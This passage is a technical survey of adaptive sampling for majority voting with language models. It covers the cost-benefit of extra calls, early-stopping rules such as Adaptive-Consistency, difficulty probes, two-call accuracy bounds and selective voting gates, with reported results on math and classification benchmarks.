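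Extra attempts are also more useful when a tester compares two methods on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out in the difference. More of the remaining error then comes from random variation between runs, and extra attempts reduce that error. But if one method does better on some questions and worse on others, the result still depends on which questions are in the test, and only more questions can reduce that uncertainty.

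## Deciding how many calls to make

An extra call is worth making if the accuracy it is expected to add is worth more than it costs:

$$\Delta A \times V > c$$

Here Δ*A* is the expected gain in accuracy, *V* is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of the call.

In Loo's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, accuracy rose by 1.2 points from one sample to three and by another 0.4 from three to 15. Over 1,000 questions, the first increase would add 12 right answers for 2,000 extra calls, or 167 calls per added answer. The second would add four more for another 12,000 calls, or 3,000 per added answer. If a right answer is worth 1,000 calls, it makes sense to go from one sample to three but not from three to 15. The 0.4-point gain is a difference of at most two questions in the test, so the true number of calls per added answer in the second step could be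 very different.

Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that an early gain or loss from voting need not persist, so looking only one call ahead can mislead. It is safer to compare whole budgets and choose the *N* that maximizes accuracy × *V* − *N* × *c*.

It is hard to estimate how much another call will help before making it. This is easiest when a reward model scores every answer and the system returns the best one. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a known average and spread. If the best score so far is average, the expected gain from one more sample is 0.40 standard deviations. If the best score is one standard deviation above average, the expected gain falls to 0.08, and at two it is 0.008. If a sample must raise the score by an expected 0.05 standard deviations to justify its cost, the system should stop once its best answer scores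 about 1.25 standard deviations above average.

In practice the average and spread differ from question to question. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from the first three answers, updates the estimates after each new one, and stops when the expected gain falls below the cost of another sample. On three sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.5 samples and scored 54.0%, compared with 55.2% for the best of 32. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B averaged 15.8 samples and scored 32.8%, compared with 33.4%. But the method maximises the reward model's score, so a wrong answer with a high score also ends the search.

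### Stopping when the vote looks settled

A plain vote has no scores, but further samples can only help if they change the winner. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which estimates after every sample whether the current leader is likely to stay ahead:

1. Draw a sample and update the vote counts.
2. Take the votes for the leading answer, *v*₁, and the runner-up, *v*₂, and calculate the probability that the leader is really the more likely of the two.
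3. Stop and return the leader if this probability is above 0.95 or the number of samples has reached a limit, usually 40. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The calculation in step 2 ignores all other answers and starts by treating every possible split between the top two as equally plausible. The probability is then the part of a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1 that lies above one half, which works out to

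$$\frac{1}{2^{\,v_1+v_2+1}}\sum_{j=0}^{v_1}\binom{v_1+v_2+1}{j}$$

Sampling continues at 3–0, where this value is 0.94, and stops at 4–0, where it is 0.97. For sampling to stop, the leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, eight if it has two, and nine if it has three.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested Adaptive-Consistency on 17 datasets with three models. It used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The largest saving, 7.9 times fewer samples with no loss of accuracy, came on true-or-false logical expressions. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples per question instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. The saved samples can also go to harder questions. At an average of ten samples per question on GSM8K, Adaptive-Consistency was about 3 points more accurate than a vote that gave every question ten.

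*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler rule called early-stopping self-consistency. It draws samples in windows of five or eight and stops as soon as all the answers in a window agree. If it reaches the sample limit without a unanimous window, it votes over all the samples.

A window of *w* samples is unanimous with a probability equal to the sum of the answer probabilities, each raised to the power *w*. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, a window of five is unanimous 77% of the time, and the rule uses about 6.5 samples on average. If the top answer has a probability of 60% and the others are scattered, only 8% of windows are unanimous, and the average is about 31 samples out of a possible 40. The measured savings follow the same pattern:

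| Model | GSM8K, average samples (limit 40) | MATH, average samples (limit 64) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.2 | 62.5 |

Accuracy with early stopping was within 0.02 points of the full vote in all six cases. However, the paper's theoretical guarantee is too strong. It limits the chance of stopping on an answer other than the most common one to about 0.2% for windows of eight samples. If a model splits evenly between two answers, a single window is unanimous for a given one of them 0.4% of the time, and the chance of stopping on that answer over eight windows is 3%. Near-even splits must have been rare in the experiments, because early stopping and the full vote agreed on at least 99.1% of questions in Li and colleagues' reported comparisons.

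Drawing fewer samples doesn't always cost less. Some services return several samples for one request and charge for the prompt once, but Adaptive-Consistency sends a new request for every sample. In Li and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it generated 813 tokens per question instead of the fixed vote's 2,909, but used 4,930 prompt tokens instead of 497. It cost 0.87 cents per question, compared with 0.84 for the fixed vote and 0.52 for the window method. Prompt caching now reduces the cost of resending the prompt, but not the delay from sampling in sequence. A question on which the samples disagree can take 40 sequential steps, or eight with windows of five.

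Both rules carry a small risk of returning a different answer from the full vote. If that risk is unacceptable, a system can wait to stop until the remaining votes can't change the winner, which *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calls exact locking. With a limit of 40 calls, this takes at least 20 identical answers, so most of the saving on easy questions is lost.

Knowing how concentrated a model's answers usually are allows an earlier stop. For a two-answer question where the model gives its preferred answer with probability *p*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the lead needed to identify that answer with an error rate of δ:

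$$v_1 - v_2 \ge \frac{\log((1-\delta)/\delta)}{\log(p/(1-p))}$$

For 95% confidence, *p* = 0.8 requires a lead of three, which takes about five samples on average, while *p* = 0.6 requires a lead of eight, which takes about 37. With more possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, but counting only the leader, the runner-up and all other answers combined is provably just as efficient when the required confidence is very high. A developer can estimate the typical probabilities from the same model's past answers to similar questions.

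These rules also assume that whoever runs them follows them. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider who charges per sample can generate more samples than the rule requires and make each extra sample look necessary.

### Why agreement can't expose a consistent mistake

Adaptive-Consistency stops sampling at 95% confidence that the leading answer is the model's most common one, which may still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the first four samples all give it in 66% of cases, and sampling stops there. The votes look the same as those for an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time.

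Stopping early does no extra harm in such cases, because the full vote would have used more calls to return the same wrong answer. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore expect their method to fail wherever ordinary voting fails. The danger is treating an early stop as evidence that the answer is right.

Althoubi cites an experiment that measured this limitation with 15 samples per question. It tried to detect errors by how much the samples differed in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that every sample repeated. The repeated errors didn't become rarer in larger models.

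Solving a problem by a different method can test an answer better than repeating the same one. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, and can stop if the two results match. It runs the Adaptive-Consistency rule alongside, in case only one format suits the problem. A match can rule out an arithmetic slip, but a model that misreads the question may do so in both formats.

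### Estimating difficulty before sampling

Adaptive-Consistency needs at least four samples even on a trivial question. Several newer methods try to recognise easy questions in advance and answer them with a single sample. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates difficulty from the model's internal state after it processes the question but before it writes anything. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) estimates difficulty on a continuous scale, rather than classing questions as easy or hard, and sets the number of samples accordingly.

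In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on mathematics problems labelled by difficulty. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the activity of selected neurons. Questions it rates easier than the test set's average get one sample. The others get batches of up to five samples until one answer has more than half the votes. The table gives average samples per question and accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

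| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed vote | 40 / 66.7% | 40 / 16.7% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 11.3 / 66.8% | 32.6 / 16.7% |
| Early stopping in windows | 16.0 / 66.8% | 37.6 / 16.7% |
| Difficulty probe | 6.7 / 69.6% | 26.2 / 13.3% |

The older rules save few tokens on AIME because this model's answers rarely agree there. Adaptive-Consistency even used more tokens than the fixed vote (39,300 per question against 37,300) because it processed the question again for each sample.

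The probe's advantage is harder to interpret. Its stopping rule for hard questions requires only half the votes, while the other two require 95% confidence or a unanimous window, so some of the saving comes from a lower standard of agreement. Its higher score on MATH-500 is probably due to chance or a difference in setup, since replacing votes with single answers shouldn't add 3 points. The AIME loss is one question out of 30. The cut-off between easy and hard is relative to the test set, so some questions get only one sample even when they are all hard for the model. The method also needs access to the model's neurons, which commercial services don't provide.

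With a batch of questions and a fixed total budget, a system can instead move samples from one question to another. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DynScaling*, give every question a few samples and then send more to those with the highest priority:

$$u_i + k\sqrt{\frac{\log B}{B_i}}$$

Here *u* is the share of question *i*'s samples that disagree with its leading answer, *B* is the total budget used so far, *Bᵢ* is the amount used on that question, and *k* sets how strongly to favour questions with few samples. If all eight samples agree, *u* is 0, and if only four give the leading answer, it is 0.5. Disagreement is an imperfect proxy for expected gain, because *u* is highest when every sample gives a different answer, even if the model has almost no chance of solving the question.

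### Two calls on a labelled test

A developer can first test whether voting suits the task, instead of deciding question by question. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, two calls per question on a set with known answers can bound the accuracy of any larger vote. This method doesn't assume that questions fall into two groups of difficulty, as the formula for the best number of votes does.

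Accuracy measured with one call per question can't show whether voting will help. A model that scores 75% might have a 75% chance of being right on every question, in which case a majority vote over three calls raises accuracy to 84%. Or it might give the same answer every time, right on three quarters of the questions and wrong on the rest, in which case voting changes nothing. A second call on each question helps to tell these cases apart, because the two answers would often differ in the first case but never in the second.

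Let *r* be the share of questions on which both calls are right, *s* the share on which one is right and one is wrong, and *w* the share on which both are wrong. Single-call accuracy is *r* + *s*/2. Liu's limits on the accuracy of three votes can then be written as

$$\text{lowest} = r + \frac{s^2}{s + 2w} \qquad \text{highest} = r + \frac{2rs}{s + 2r}$$

| Both right | Split | Both wrong | One call | Three votes |
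|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 78% to 84% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 75% | 72% to 79% |

Voting must help in the first row but may hurt in the second. If we knew only the 75%, the range would be 72% to 84% in both rows.

The limits can't be narrower, because some mix of questions reaches each one. In the first row, the lowest value occurs when the model is always right on 37.5% of the questions and right 60% of the time on the others. The highest occurs when it is right 80% of the time on about 94% of the questions and never right on the rest. In the second row, the lowest value occurs when the model is always right on 69% of the questions and right only 20% of the time on the others, where voting lowers its accuracy.

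Three votes are certain to beat one call if the lowest value is above *r* + *s*/2, which simplifies to

$$s > 2w$$

Split pairs have to be more than twice as common as pairs where both calls are wrong. The first row meets this condition, with 30% split and 10% both wrong, but the second doesn't, with 10% split and 20% both wrong. Three votes also can't raise or lower accuracy by more than half the split share.

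A guarantee for a three-call vote doesn't extend to larger votes. With the pairs in the first row, the accuracy of a very large vote could be anywhere from 62.5% to 100%. It would be about 62.5% if the model were right slightly less than half the time on 37.5% of the questions and about 90% of the time on the others. A three-call vote would barely lower accuracy on the first group, but a very large vote would get all of those questions wrong.

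The shares also have to be measured on enough labelled questions. In the first row, the split share exceeds twice the both-wrong share by 10 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 16 points with 100 questions and 5 points with 1,000.

Liu tested the method with three small open models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). In two settings chosen beforehand, with 6,144 new questions each, the two-call results guaranteed that three votes would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, after allowing for sampling error. With a third call on 1,024 of the questions, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. In another setting, Qwen2.5-7B's two answers differed on only 0.6% of questions, and the method showed that three votes could add no more than 0.46 points, so a developer could rule out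 voting there without trying it.

Both guaranteed gains came at a temperature of 2, which is unusually high. On QQP, raising Llama 3.1 8B's temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered its single-call accuracy but increased the five-vote gain from −0.06 to 2.57 points. Some of the gain from voting at a high temperature only recovers accuracy lost by raising the temperature, so a developer should compare final accuracies as well as gains. Voting can also change which of two models is more accurate. With one call, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points less accurate on QNLI than Llama at 0.2, but with five votes it was 1.04 points more accurate.

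The guarantee is less useful when a question has many possible answers. The lower limit still holds, but the upper one doesn't, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes. On GSM8K, Liu's majority vote was right more often than a single call, but two calls weren't enough to show that voting would help. Like the one-round forecasts for self-refinement, the method also relies on future questions resembling the labelled ones.

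### Skipping the vote on some questions

Even where voting raises average accuracy, most questions don't need it. *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, discussed earlier for its comparison of five votes with one temperature-0 answer, also examined how much a system could gain by voting selectively. It tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

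The point of comparison was an oracle gate, which uses the correct answers to trigger a vote only where voting fixes a wrong first answer. Always voting fixes the same answers but also replaces some right answers with wrong ones. With Qwen at normal precision on GSM8K, voting fixed the first answer on 12.0% of questions and spoiled it on 10.5%, so always voting raised accuracy only from 39.0% to 40.5%, while the oracle gate reached 51.0%.

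If the first answer counts as one of the *N* votes and the gate calls for a vote on a share *g* of the questions, the average number of calls is

$$1 + (N-1)g$$

The oracle voted on 4% to 12.5% of questions, depending on the model and test, so it used 23% to 30% as many calls as voting on every question. Its accuracy was 1.09 to 1.74 times that of voting on every question.

A real gate has to decide whether to vote without access to the correct answers. The study tried three such gates. One used only the model's average confidence in its tokens, one combined 12 features of the question and the first answer, such as length and token entropy, and one was a small neural network. The study set each gate to skip as many votes as possible while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The table shows the best gate for each model, with the two tests combined. The accuracies are calculated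 from the study's published rates.

| Model | First answer | Always vote | Oracle gate | Real gate | Calls with real gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 28.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 1.56 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | 16.5% | 17.0% | 24.8% | 16.8% | 1.03 |
| Gemma | 30.0% | 36.3% | 40.0% | 35.8% | 3.21 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 12.5% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 14.5% | 2.68 |

The real gates cut the number of calls by 36% to 79% but recovered none of the oracle's extra accuracy. The largest savings are the least impressive, because never voting would have kept 95% of the accuracy of always voting for Qwen and 97% for its compressed version. The gate for the compressed version skipped 99.3% of the votes. The Gemma results are better evidence that a gate can work, because voting added several points of accuracy there and the gate kept most of that gain with about half to two thirds of the calls.

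Even that result is uncertain, because the study chose each gate's threshold on the same questions it used to report the results. The lower bounds of the confidence intervals for the share of accuracy kept range from 76% to 86%. If the first answer can't count as a vote, the smallest saving falls from 36% to 25%.

No gate could match the oracle, because part of the oracle's advantage is luck. Its choice between two answers is based on which one is right, even on questions where another five samples would have produced a different winner. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winner had at most two of the five votes. Voting over more samples would correct some of these errors, but the study tested only five.

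The results still fit those on GPQA Diamond, where gates based on agreement and entropy also failed to identify the questions that voting harms. They also fit the results on revision, where gates helped on some tasks but missed large gains on others. A gate is more dependable for saving calls than for raising accuracy. It can also save calls that Adaptive-Consistency can't, since a skipped question takes one call and Adaptive-Consistency takes at least four. A system could use a gate first and an early-stopping rule on the remaining questions, but the study didn't compare the two approaches or test them together.
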